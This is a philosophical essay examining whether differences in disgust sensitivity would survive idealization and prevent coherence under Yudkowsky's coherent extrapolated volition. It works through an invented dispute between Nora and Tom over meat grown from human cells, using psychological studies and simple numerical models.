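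Defenders of premise 3 would therefore have to go further than Hume and hold that differences of temperament can make moral disagreements blameless too. They could point out that Hume expects people's humours to affect how strongly they blame things as well as how much they like them, which could decide a borderline case like the meat.

### How reflection could drive people apart

Even if people start with similar values, they will end up agreeing only if reflection shrinks their differences, or at least doesn't enlarge them. Hubin thinks it could easily enlarge them. Two people who want slightly different tax rates might each look for the principles behind their view, until one wants radical equality and the other a society with very little government. Nora and Tom's disagreement about food could similarly spread to many other questions if she develops her dislike of the meat into a general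 theory of respect for the human body and he develops his tolerance into a theory of personal freedom.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree about values today partly because they have reflected so little on morality. People also agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, and people face social pressure to conform.

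The comparison depends on whether disgust affects only where Nora's moral views start or also how they change. Suppose it affects only the start, moral views lie along a line, and Nora and Tom start 2.5 units apart. If each takes 100 random steps of one unit, they will typically end up √(2.5² + 200), or about 14.4, units apart. If they had started in the same place, the distance would be √200, or about 14.1, so disgust would account for almost none of the final distance between them.

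If disgust also pulled Nora a tenth of a unit further from Tom at every step, it would move them 1,000 units apart after 10,000 steps, whereas random steps alone would typically move them only about 141 units apart. So premise 3 is much stronger if Nora's disgust keeps influencing her as she reflects, for instance each time she imagines a world in which people eat the meat.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, raises a related problem for Yudkowsky in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky fears that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a future with almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of a very powerful human whose values differed slightly from other people's. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care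 about preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith describes the idea that people's values would converge after reflection as a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith argues that similar bodies, genes and brains don't guarantee similar values at the extremes, though he doesn't think humans are hopelessly divided and expects that many people with that much power would still create a fairly good future. Disgust could work the same way on a smaller scale. Nora and Tom agree about rotten meat, which people have always dealt with, but disagree about a product that only new technology makes possible. As technology creates more such products, they may find more to disagree about.

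### Whether the outcome depends on moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths for people to discover, although people might learn these truths and not care about them. If there are none, people must rely on their own ways of reflecting, which also differ. They must decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to move from what they believe now. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices "free parameters" and see no reason why everyone would make them the same way.

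They also doubt that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, which directly challenges the appeal to human nature. Shared human preferences seem to them too weak to make people agree. If something else did, such as much better arguments for the correct view, it would probably lead other intelligent beings to agree too.

However, they are asking whether people would agree on what a nearly ideal future looks like, down to which experiences are best and how to weigh different goods against each other. Nora and Tom need much less agreement than that. Two people could disagree about all of those things and still agree that adults may eat what they like. So even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right to be pessimistic about agreement on the ideal future, people could still agree on quite a few particular questions.

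### Whether each person has a single idealized self

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about what Nora would want after idealization. Carlsmith questions this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which considers the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if an idealized version of that person would value it. One problem is that the result may depend on the order in which the person learns things. Nora might read Kass on the wisdom of repugnance and then visit the laboratory that grows the meat, or visit the laboratory first. She would know the same facts either way, but the first experience could affect how she interpreted the second.

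Hubin similarly argues that a person could almost certainly start from one set of desires, make no mistakes, and arrive at either of two different sets. If so, two people exactly like Nora could end up on opposite sides, and we would not need a difference in disgust sensitivity to explain why.

Someone also has to choose the method of idealization, and the choice can favour one side. Philosophers often ask what a person would want after calm reflection, but Carlsmith asks why what we want when calm should count for more than what we want when emotional. A method that requires calm weakens Nora's disgust before she begins to reflect, while one that requires her to imagine the meat vividly may strengthen it. Letting people choose their own methods doesn't avoid the problem, since Nora and Tom may choose differently and Nora may not know which to choose.

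Even if Nora wished to be rid of her disgust, idealizing her might not remove it. Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would expect an idealized Harriet to lose the cruel desire, but Carlsmith points out that her wish to lose it is also a desire, and asks why it should take priority. CEV gives some priority to such wishes because it is based on what people would want if they had more of the character they wish to have. But this is a choice about how to idealize people, and the facts about Harriet don't require it.

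Idealization can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks, even if those versions disagreed about a lot else. Similarly, nearly every idealized version of Nora would oppose selling meat that makes people ill, though they might disagree about the meat grown from human cells.

### Whether an inherited temperament strengthens the case

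The most general arguments against convergence don't depend on temperament. If one person could reach two different results without making a mistake, two people with the same temperament could also disagree. Inherited disgust is only an illustration against Smith's original claim about all rational beings, because describing a possible being that reasoned perfectly and wanted something else would be enough to refute it.

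Lasting differences in disgust sensitivity count for more against the appeal to human nature, which depends on how alike people are. They show that people differ in at least one way that might affect their values. It matters less that these differences are partly heritable, since an aversion acquired in childhood may be just as persistent and just as resistant to facts and arguments.

Heritability does provide some evidence that the differences don't come mainly from false beliefs. If Nora felt more disgust than Tom only because someone had misinformed her about germs, learning the truth might remove the difference. Genetic influence makes that kind of explanation less likely for much of the variation between people, although genes could work partly by affecting what people experience and come to believe. But this evidence is about feelings rather than the values that premise 3 concerns.

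Nora might even trust her disgust less if she learned that she had inherited a strong tendency to feel it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Betty is passionate about a cause but would give it up if she knew that her passion came from a desire to impress a friend. But Tom's tolerance may be inherited too, so he would have as much reason to doubt his own reaction. Learning about the genetics could therefore leave both of them less certain without persuading Nora to agree with Tom.

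## What extrapolation would do to differences in disgust

CEV prescribes a particular idealization, so general arguments about ideal reasoners don't settle whether Nora and Tom would still differ in their values. Most of the clauses in Yudkowsky's formula describe a change to a person, so we can apply them to Nora and Tom and ask how each clause would affect their dispute over the meat grown from human cells.

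### A model of attitudes

Whether someone wants a practice banned depends on how much disgust they feel at it, how much weight they give that disgust as a reason for a ban, and what they believe about the practice's effects. A simple model combines these:

opposition = (weight × disgust) + believed harm

Believed harm is negative if the person thinks the practice does more good than harm. As before, suppose people want a ban if their opposition exceeds 10, and the meat causes 18 units of disgust in Nora and 6 in Tom. Both give their disgust a weight of 1. Nora also suspects the meat spreads disease, which adds 3, while Tom thinks it spares animals, which subtracts 2. Nora's opposition is 1 × 18 + 3 = 21 and Tom's is 1 × 6 − 2 = 4, so only Nora wants a ban.

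The clauses of CEV mainly affect different terms:

| Clause | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Believed harm |
| "Thought faster" | Weight |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Disgust |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Weight, perhaps disgust |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Weight |

The clauses on convergence and coherence are about when the AI should act. The last clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the whole procedure rewrite itself.

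Real people don't keep the three terms separate. Someone who feels disgust at a product may start to believe it is dangerous, or the belief may come first and lead to disgust. The model is still useful because two people can agree about a ban even if they never come to feel the same.

### Knowing more

Suppose Nora and Tom care equally about animals, and both learn that the meat is safe and spares animals. Each then has a believed harm of −2. Nora's opposition falls to 16 and Tom's stays at 4. The gap shrinks from 17 to 12, and disgust accounts for all of the remaining gap.

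Beliefs may matter more than these invented numbers suggest. Royzman et al. (2011) describe earlier research in which beliefs about harm predicted whether people saw an act as a moral matter better than negative feelings did. The acts were spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings, which psychologists often treat as harmless. If Nora's objection rests on a belief about harm, the facts alone might end it. But people may also look for harms to justify an objection they already have, in which case Nora would respond to evidence of safety by looking for another reason to object.

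Knowledge might reduce disgust too. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance* (Intemann, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people react to new biotechnologies. People who know more science tend to find these technologies less disgusting. That may be because they understand the risks better, but it may also be because they are more used to the technologies or trust scientists more.

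Other findings in the review suggest that facts have a limited effect on disgust. People find a glass of water disgusting after an insect has been in it, and still think of it as contaminated after someone has boiled or filtered it, although most presumably know that boiling kills germs. In another experiment, people generally believed that vitamin D3 was good for them, but some were reluctant to drink milk with the vitamin added, and almost half were unsure whether shops should sell more products like it.

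Intemann and colleagues trace disgust at biotechnology to the wish to avoid germs, a preference for natural things, and conflict with moral or religious beliefs. Learning that the meat is safe would address only the worry about germs. Nora could accept every fact about the meat and still be revolted because it is unnatural or comes from a human body.

### Thinking longer and better

Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, they would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He also uses the phrase for thinking smarter. For Nora, the question is whether more and better thinking would lower the weight she gives her disgust. Once she knows the facts, a modest drop would be enough, because she stops wanting a ban when the weight falls to two thirds (⅔ × 18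 − 2 = 10).

The most relevant experiments are about *reappraisal*, which means thinking about a situation in a way that makes it less upsetting. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?*, people do this by concentrating on an intellectual description of why they feel as they do. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions* (2012), Feinberg, Willer and colleagues report three studies of reappraisal and disgusting moral dilemmas. People who reappraised more deliberated longer and relied less on intuition. People told to reappraise an upsetting film also reacted less strongly to the dilemmas afterwards, and so made fewer intuitive judgements.

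In *Gut Check*, Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues (2013) tested the effect on a political question. They showed people a video of men kissing and told some viewers to reappraise their reactions. Conservatives given this instruction then supported same-sex marriage more than other conservatives did, and about as much as liberals did. The experiment resembles Nora's case because what people saw was closely related to what they judged.

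*Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes* (Lee, Sohn and Fowler, 2013) describes an experiment in which 122 people looked at pictures with no political content, such as a cockroach and a dirty toilet. Some were told to reappraise the pictures, by viewing them in a detached way or thinking of something positive about them. Others were told to hide their feelings, and a control group just looked carefully. Those who reappraised felt about half a standard deviation less disgust than the control group, and gave purity less importance in their moral judgements by a similar margin.

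Lee and colleagues then measured the disgust sensitivity of 90 people before showing them the pictures, and asked for their views on 32 political issues afterwards. With each extra point of disgust sensitivity, support for conservative policies rose by 0.82 among people who didn't reappraise and by 0.25 among those who did. If reflection had the same effect on everyone, differences in disgust would produce less than a third as much political disagreement.

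These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded 22 of the original 112 people for not using the right strategy, including seven of the 33 they had told to reappraise. Those seven may have been the people who found the pictures hardest to bear, so excluding them makes the groups less comparable. A caption in the paper also gives different slopes, 0.76 and 0.20. And since a passing feeling of disgust seems to have little or no effect on people's judgements of unrelated acts, looking calmly at a disgusting picture probably wouldn't change anyone's politics much.

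Even if the effect is real, people who reappraise may be feeling less disgust rather than giving their disgust less weight. Gross (1998) showed 120 people a disgusting film and found that those who reappraised it felt less disgust.

Reappraisal also isn't the same as thinking well. The experimenters told participants to feel less, and the condition that Nora "thought faster" doesn't require her to do that. Someone who watched an act of cruelty with the same detachment might also judge it less harshly, but we wouldn't conclude that thinking clearly leads people to accept cruelty. The experiments show that people can loosen the connection between their disgust and their judgements, but not that Nora would choose to do so if she thought for longer.

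### Whether experts escape their temperaments

Another approach is to look at people who have already thought hard about a subject. Feltz and Cokely (2024), in *Diversity and Disagreement*, argue that some philosophical disagreements come partly from personality and persist among experts. Their main example is free will. Extraverts are more likely than introverts to say that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events cause everything they do.

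To see whether knowledge removes this difference, the two researchers and a colleague gave German participants a personality questionnaire, a story about a world in which everything has earlier causes, and ten true-or-false statements about the free will debate. People who knew more about the debate were less likely to think that freedom was possible in such a world. But warmth, one part of extraversion, still explained about 5% of the variation in answers after the researchers controlled for knowledge, compared with about 4% for people in general.

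If disgust works the same way, Nora and Tom might both change their minds as they learned more, while Nora remained more inclined than Tom to want things banned. But the evidence for this is thin. Philosophy graduate students who tried out the knowledge test averaged only 2.9 points out of 10, and participants in the main study seem to have averaged about 1.5, so there can't have been many experts among them. The study also measured warmth, not disgust.

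Feltz and Cokely also describe a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who gave moral dilemmas to ethicists, other philosophers and people without philosophical training. The order of the dilemmas influenced the ethicists' judgements about as much as everyone else's. Some critics reply that it can be reasonable to judge a case differently after thinking about another one. Even so, years of training don't seem to automatically protect people from irrelevant influences, and disgust could be one of these. But CEV would involve far more thought than any ethicist has time for, and we can't tell from human experts whether that would be enough to protect against such influences.

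### Growing up together

Yudkowsky included "had grown up farther together" because he didn't want the AI to predict what people would become if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. He hoped the clause would capture the social influences that make people nicer. He describes the ideal version of the procedure as giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinions would be after growing up for fifty years. Over fifty years, Nora could get used to many of the things that disgust her now.

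In *Hedonic "adaptation"*, Rozin (2008) found that medical students who were dissecting a body became less disgusted by death and damaged bodies over several months, but not by other disgusting things. They didn't even adapt to bodies that were still warm. Nora might likewise get used to this meat and then be revolted by the next new product.

Laboratory experiments suggest that disgust fades slowly. In *Preliminary examination of disgust learning as a potential OCD endophenotype*, researchers showed people cheese and pita bread. They followed one food with a video of someone vomiting half the time, and paired the other only with waterfalls. People came to find the food paired with vomiting more disgusting, but the difference went away after both foods appeared several times without any video. Psychologists call this fading of a learned reaction *extinction*.

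Extinction isn't always so complete. *Is Disgust More Resistant to Extinction Than Fear?* (Mitchell, Coifman and Olatunji, 2024) combined 14 results on learned disgust with 14 on learned fear, and found that disgust was harder to extinguish. *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?* (Zeng, Lv and Zheng, 2021) found the same in a single experiment. In therapy, too, exposing patients to what they dread reduces disgust more slowly than fear, according to *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*.

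Easily disgusted people may also lose less of their disgust. In *Acquisition and maintenance of disgust reactions in an OCD analogue sample*, researchers showed people a picture they had learned to find disgusting, then followed it with something pleasant. This removed only part of the disgust in people who worried a lot about contamination. The same fifty years might therefore reduce Tom's disgust more than Nora's.

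But slow extinction is different from incomplete extinction. Suppose Nora knows the facts, still gives her disgust a weight of 1, and loses 5% of her disgust at the meat each year. After eight years, her disgust would have fallen from 18 to just under 12, and she would no longer want a ban. After fifty years, it would be about 1.4. If it levelled off at 13 instead, she would always want a ban. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show which is more likely.

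History offers some evidence about longer periods. Yudkowsky points out that in America in 1800, even most people who wanted to abolish slavery would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. Americans today presumably still differ in how easily they feel disgust, but those differences no longer cause much disagreement about interracial marriage, because it disgusts hardly anyone.

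In the model, this changes the practice's power to disgust people, not anyone's sensitivity. We earlier multiplied Nora's sensitivity of 3 by the meat's strength of 6 to get a disgust of 18. If growing up with the meat halved its strength to 3, Nora's disgust would be 9 and Tom's would be 3. She would still be three times as sensitive as he is, but neither would want a ban.

Growing up together could also have the opposite effect. People who hear their friends call something revolting may come to feel that it is. Nora might avoid the meat for the whole fifty years, and so never get used to it, and might persuade others to avoid it too. Yudkowsky allows that CEV might exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, but the choice of which to exclude must depend on someone's values.

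### Whether disgust should count

The remaining clauses concern what people think of their own desires. To illustrate "were more the people we wished we were", Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in celestial beings. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

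If Nora believes that disgust is never a good reason to restrict other people, and hopes to become more tolerant, her case is like Fred's. Her wish for a ban would not be part of her volition, even if she still found the meat revolting.

It matters that Fred already disapproves of hatred, because we could discredit almost anything by asking only what he would think once a feeling had faded. A father whose love for his daughter faded might regret the money he had spent on her, but that doesn't make his love a mistake. Likewise, if a less easily disgusted Nora would drop her objection, that doesn't show the objection was wrong unless she also wants her disgust to have less influence.

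Yudkowsky's argument against extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred also applies to leaving out disgust. He objects that the AI's programmers would be relying on their own judgement that compassion is good and hatred is bad. He would rather have the AI extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements. By the same reasoning, Nora should decide whether her disgust counts.

Thoughtful people have come to opposite conclusions about this. Kass trusts repugnance as a source of wisdom, but his own extended even to licking an ice cream cone in public, which he condemned as "catlike" in 1994.

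The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a bad basis for law. Majorities have repeatedly directed it at groups such as Jews, women and gay men. Angry people can point to a harm that others can check, but disgust, she argues, rests on magical ideas about contamination and a wish to deny that humans are animals. Her argument is strongest where it relies on history. The idea that people feel disgust at reminders of their animal nature is doubtful, as we saw with the animal reminder items of the Disgust Scale.

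Daniel Kelly, also a philosopher, argues in *Yuck!* (2011) that disgust evolved as a defence against poisons and parasites and later came to enforce social rules as well. It is oversensitive because avoiding some harmless things is safer than eating one deadly thing. Kelly therefore thinks that people's disgust at a practice is no evidence that the practice is wrong.

Some psychologists agree. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, a review by Russell and Giner-Sorolla concludes that disgust is an unreliable moral guide because it does not respond to intentions, harm or whether an act can be justified. But Clark and Fessler (2014) defend disgust as morally beneficial in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*. They argue that critics of disgust have brought liberal values into research that should not take those values for granted.

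Kelly's argument should have some effect on Nora, whatever her temperament. If she trusts her disgust because she thinks it detects something bad about the meat, evidence that disgust produces many false alarms gives her a reason to trust it less. But she might instead believe that some ways of treating the human body are degrading in themselves, and that a person who felt no disgust at them would be missing something. Evidence about germs and evolution has less force against that view.

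### Whether easily disgusted people stand by their disgust

How people feel about being disgusted is weak evidence of what they would choose, because people can dislike a feeling and still trust it. A guilty conscience is unpleasant, for example, but few people think they would be better without one. So although people who are often disgusted also tend to mind it more, people like Nora may not want to be rid of the feeling.

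How people handle their disgust may be better evidence. *Gut Check* found that people who reappraise their disgust more often tend to be less conservative, regardless of how sensitive to it they are. In the model, two people who feel the same disgust could therefore differ in how much they let it affect their views. Lee and colleagues found something similar for reappraisal of emotions in general, which correlated at −.22 with support for conservative policies among 120 people and at −.16 with calling oneself conservative among 199.

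These correlations are small, and people may reappraise disgust only to feel better, not because they think it misled them. A more direct approach would be to ask easily disgusted people whether they would take a harmless pill that halved their disgust, and whether they would want their views on other people's behaviour to change as a result. Someone who wanted the pill to spare them nausea, but worried that it would make them too permissive, would agree with Kass.

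### The circularity

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people decide which of their desires count. The AI would determine whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what his volition is. But Nora's disgust might influence whether she wants it to count. If the thought of a society that ignores disgust revolts her, she will want her disgust to count, while Tom, who feels no such revulsion, will see no reason to count his.

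Yudkowsky remarks that extrapolation works through the part of a person that says "Yuck", which makes this more of a problem. In Nora, that part may include her disgust, in which case she has to judge her disgust partly by using it.

Yudkowsky saw that the AI can't find out what wisdom is by asking what people would think if they were wiser, because it would already need to know what "wiser" means. He proposed asking what people would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, using the answer to improve the extrapolated people, and asking again until the answer stops changing.

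Asking repeatedly avoids the logical circle, but people with different temperaments might still reach different answers. Suppose Nora and Tom reconsider in each round how much weight to give their disgust. If weight × disgust is above 8, they feel strongly enough to double the weight, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise they halve it. Tom's disgust is only 6, so his weight shrinks towards zero wherever it starts. Nora's disgust is 18, so her weight rises to 1 if it starts above 0.44 (8 ÷ 18) and shrinks towards zero if it starts lower.

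The order of the clauses would then matter. If the AI asked Nora at once, while her weight was still 1, she would keep her disgust. If it first had her think until her weight fell to 0.4, or let her get used to the meat until her disgust fell below 8, she would discard her disgust. She would be content with either result, and the example doesn't show which order is right.

However, the example assumes that Nora judges principles by how disgusting they are, which isn't obviously true even of very easily disgusted people. The pathogen items on which Nora scores high are about mould and sweaty palms, and the principle "people may eat what they like" has little in common with either.

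Nora might even trust her disgust less than Tom trusts his. She has probably recoiled from many things she knew were harmless, such as chocolate in the shape of dog droppings. Tom recoils less often, and when he does, it is more likely to be from something dangerous, like rotten meat. If they thought about how reliable their disgust had been, Nora would remember more false alarms, so the sensitivity that makes her want bans would also have given her more evidence against relying on her disgust.

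### How much of the difference would remain

Once Nora and Tom know the facts, whether they agree about the meat depends only on what Nora decides about her disgust. Tom's opposition is 6 − 2 = 4 if he keeps his disgust and −2 if he discards it, and he doesn't want a ban in either case. Nora's opposition is 16 if she keeps her disgust and −2 if she discards it. Premise 3 therefore holds only if people like Nora keep enough of their disgust and still treat it as a reason to restrict others.

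The second requirement is harder to meet. So far, each person in the model has had a single weight for disgust, but people can weigh their disgust differently for different purposes. Nora might let it decide what she eats and ignore it when deciding what Tom may eat. Nussbaum's and Kelly's arguments give her little reason to eat something that revolts her, but they do give her a reason not to ban it for everyone else. If she grew up with people who enjoy the meat, she would also see what they would lose under a ban, even if she never came to like it herself.

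The feeling itself seems likely to last in some form, because facts don't remove all disgust, exposure often weakens it slowly and only for particular things, and Nora may see no reason to lose a harmless dislike. The part of premise 3 about values is much less secure. Most of the changes CEV describes would probably make Nora's disgust influence her judgements of other people less, though we have no good way to estimate by how much.

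Some people would probably still want a ban. A person who agreed with Kass, knew all the facts, had considered Kelly's argument and wanted to keep their disgust at the meat would meet every condition in Yudkowsky's clauses. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for some easily disgusted people, but the evidence gives us no reason to think it holds for most of them.

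## How much agreement coherent extrapolated volition requires

According to premise 4, value differences that survive idealization would prevent coherence on the matters they concern. Suppose some people like Nora would still want the meat banned after every change that CEV describes. They would then not converge with people like Tom. But CEV requires only coherence, which is a matter of degree, and doesn't require it on every question.

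### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that acts on extrapolated volitions has to judge how reliable each one is. Yudkowsky proposes three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events or on things the AI can't find out or compute. *Muddle* is how much a volition contradicts itself. The person might not want the banana if they got one, but complain indignantly if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance volition. A medium-distance one would seem obvious to them, but only after a long education. They would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

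Nora already wants a ban, so her wish is at short distance. But it may have a lot of spread, because whether she keeps or discards her disgust could depend on the order of the extrapolation. If both results are likely, the AI can't predict whether she would want a ban. Her wish is also muddled if she wants the ban but would rather be someone who didn't. Tom's volition is clearer, because he wouldn't want a ban whether he kept his disgust or discarded it.

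### How strength and numbers combine

Coherence depends on the strength, muddle and spread of people's volitions as well as on how many people share them, so it differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. This would require each person in the minority to count about six times as much as each person in the majority.

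A person's wish adds more to coherence if it is backed by stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Counting emotions favors Nora, because the disgust that makes her want a ban also makes her want it strongly. Tom may have a settled philosophy of personal freedom, or he may hardly care.

A minority with strong feelings could even win the dispute. According to Arbital, vegans needn't seize control of CEV to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, and so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be decisive. Similarly, if most people didn't much want to eat meat grown from human cells, or much care whether others could, a minority of people like Nora might get it banned. Humankind would then have a coherent wish about the meat, and premise 4 would be false in this case.

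Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, but we can invent one to see how the number of people who want something trades off against how strongly they want it. He thinks coherence should be easier to counter than to create, so suppose a goal is coherent only if its supporters outweigh its opponents by more than two to one. Suppose also that everyone is like either Nora, who wants the AI to ban the meat, or Tom, who wants the AI to guarantee people's freedom to eat it.

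| How much each Nora cares, compared with each Tom | The guarantee is coherent if Noras are fewer than | The ban is coherent if Noras are more than |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33% | 67% |
| 3 times as much | 14% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 17% |

Between the two percentages in each row, neither goal is coherent. In the middle row, for example, when Noras make up 10% of the population, the Toms outweigh them by 90 to 30, so the guarantee is coherent. At 20%, the Toms outweigh them by only 80 to 60, so the AI has no coherent wish to act on.

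### What the AI does where people disagree

CEV doesn't have to settle every question, so a single lasting disagreement wouldn't be enough to defeat it. In a later comment, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should "only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, which isn't guaranteed to be coherent. If reflection could lead to several stable results, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them.

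That comment is about extrapolating one person, so it applies most directly to the case where Nora might either keep or discard her disgust. Arbital applies the same idea to disagreements between people, which is why the AI would leave pizza toppings alone. If people's volitions cohere on nothing, not even on wanting to avoid being turned into paperclips, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to work out what people want.

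Pizza toppings are an easy case because everyone can choose their own. Arbital also describes a case where two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You should bring one they both like or, if there isn't one, decide who wins by a coin toss or some other method. The meat is more like the juice, since the AI can't both ban it for everyone and leave Tom free to eat it.

People who disagree about the meat could still agree about a great deal else. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) accepts that people might diverge radically as they reflect, but guesses that the vast majority, including most people we would call bad, would want a world full of flourishing, fulfilled beings. Several readers disagreed, and one argued that some people enjoy having power over others and might go on wanting it. That would threaten coherence more than disgust at a kind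 of food.

More extrapolation might also reduce the agreement people already have. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may all treat their neighbours in much the same way, but the ideal universe each would design would probably be hell for the others. Armstrong therefore suggests finding humankind's coherent wishes first and extrapolating only those.

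For Nora and Tom, that order might preserve an everyday agreement, for example that nobody should serve the meat to someone who doesn't want it. One reply to Armstrong suggests that extrapolation would mostly be about particular situations in people's lives, so grand ideals would matter less. That might help the Marxist and the libertarian agree, but it could make it harder for Nora to agree with Tom, because her disgust may grow when she imagines the meat vividly.

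### Why disagreement is not spread

Yudkowsky concedes that enough spread, or unpredictability in people's volitions, would defeat CEV, because we couldn't speak of what humankind wanted, even when deciding on emergency help. In that case he wants the AI to fail safely, for instance by shutting down, rather than guess. Hibbard, in *SIAI CV critique*, thinks the prediction of volition will probably fail, because the AI can predict only a range of possible futures and there may be no single collective volition that fits all of them.

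This concession gives little support to the argument from disgust. If the AI can tell that Nora would want a ban and Tom wouldn't, their volitions disagree but have no spread. A lasting difference in temperament may even make people easier to predict.

The AI may also be able to predict a population when it can't predict individuals. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Suppose there are a million people like Nora, and each has an independent 50% chance of still wanting a ban after idealization. The AI couldn't predict which of them would want it, but the number who would is almost certain to be between 498,500 and 501,500.

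However, people who grow up together influence each other, so their chances of accepting the meat aren't independent. Perhaps nearly all the Noras would come to accept it in some futures and persuade each other never to in others. The total could then be close to zero or close to a million, and the AI would have good reason to leave the question open.

### What Nora eats and what Tom eats

Many differences in disgust concern only a person's own life, such as whether they will eat a certain meat or drink from a friend's glass. These differences don't reduce coherence, however strong or permanent they are.

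The line is less clear when contamination is involved. Nora may not want ham from a slicer that has cut the meat, and she has an interest in not eating the meat by mistake. These wishes are still about her own life, but fulfilling them would require something of other people. Labels and separate slicers would probably be enough, and Tom has little reason to object to either.

That leaves her wish that Tom not eat the meat even if she never sees, smells or touches it. This is a preference about others' conduct, and the AI can't fulfil it without frustrating Tom. A reader commenting on the Arbital page argues that such conflicts are hard to avoid, even in a very rich future. Abundance may satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. These wider preferences are almost bound to conflict, because fulfilling any of them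 takes resources.

CEV could avoid the conflict by ignoring what people want for others. Each person's extrapolated volition would then govern only their own life, and Tom would win. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point. People who begin with a collective procedure can later choose an individual one, but he thinks the reverse switch would be impossible, so any mistake in drawing the boundaries between people would be permanent.

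He gives the example of an infant, whose volition, extrapolated on its own, might not include growing up into an ordinary human. A procedure that extrapolated each person separately could then produce what he calls "super-infants", regardless of what their parents or anyone else thought. He grants that a future society might see nothing wrong with that, but he doesn't want the programmers to decide it in advance.

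Yudkowsky responds similarly to a libertarian who thinks people should have power only over themselves. He argues that building this principle in from the start would mean choosing libertarianism on behalf of humankind. Nora's preference about Tom's dinner therefore counts at first, though people might later agree to exclude preferences like hers.

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a compromise in which the AI would extrapolate each community separately. Another replied that this too would commit people to an arrangement they might come to regret. The compromise wouldn't satisfy Nora, who wants nobody anywhere to eat the meat, though it would suit someone with the same disgust who only wanted to live among people who shared it.

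### Why inaction favours Tom

If neither the ban nor the guarantee is coherent, the AI does nothing about the meat. This favors Tom over Nora, because her wish fails as soon as one company anywhere makes the meat, while he gets most of what he wants if most places allow it.

How far inaction favours Tom depends on what it means to leave options open. Yudkowsky writes that CEV should wait for humankind's decision where the future is unpredictable. On one reading, the AI would stay out of the matter. Nora could then campaign for an ordinary law against the meat, and Tom's country might pass one. On another reading, the AI would keep each person's options open, which would include stopping parliaments from banning the meat. That would give Tom the guarantee he wants, even though people's volitions don't cohere on it.

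The first reading is more plausible, because the AI is supposed to need coherent support before it intervenes. It also makes the default less favourable to Tom, since human politics would decide what happens to him. But Nora still has reason to complain, because an AI that could stop the practice and doesn't has allowed it. She may not accept that this is better than banning it.

### Whether the rules favour people who object

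Yudkowsky wrote that CEV should be conservative about saying "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'". As spread, muddle and distance increase, the case for making something happen weakens faster than the case for preventing it.

For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will enormously value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

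Giving objections more weight than requests might favour people who are easily disgusted, because disgust mainly makes people avoid and reject things, while appetite and curiosity make them try things. In the table, if a ban counted as a "no", its supporters would only have to outweigh its opponents, not double them. If Noras cared three times as much as Toms, the share of Noras needed for a ban would then fall from 40% to 25%.

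But a ban would require a lot of action. The AI would have to watch laboratories and kitchens and stop people from making the meat, for as long as anyone might try. Tom can also say "no" to the ban, and Yudkowsky's rule doesn't give Nora's "no" priority over his.

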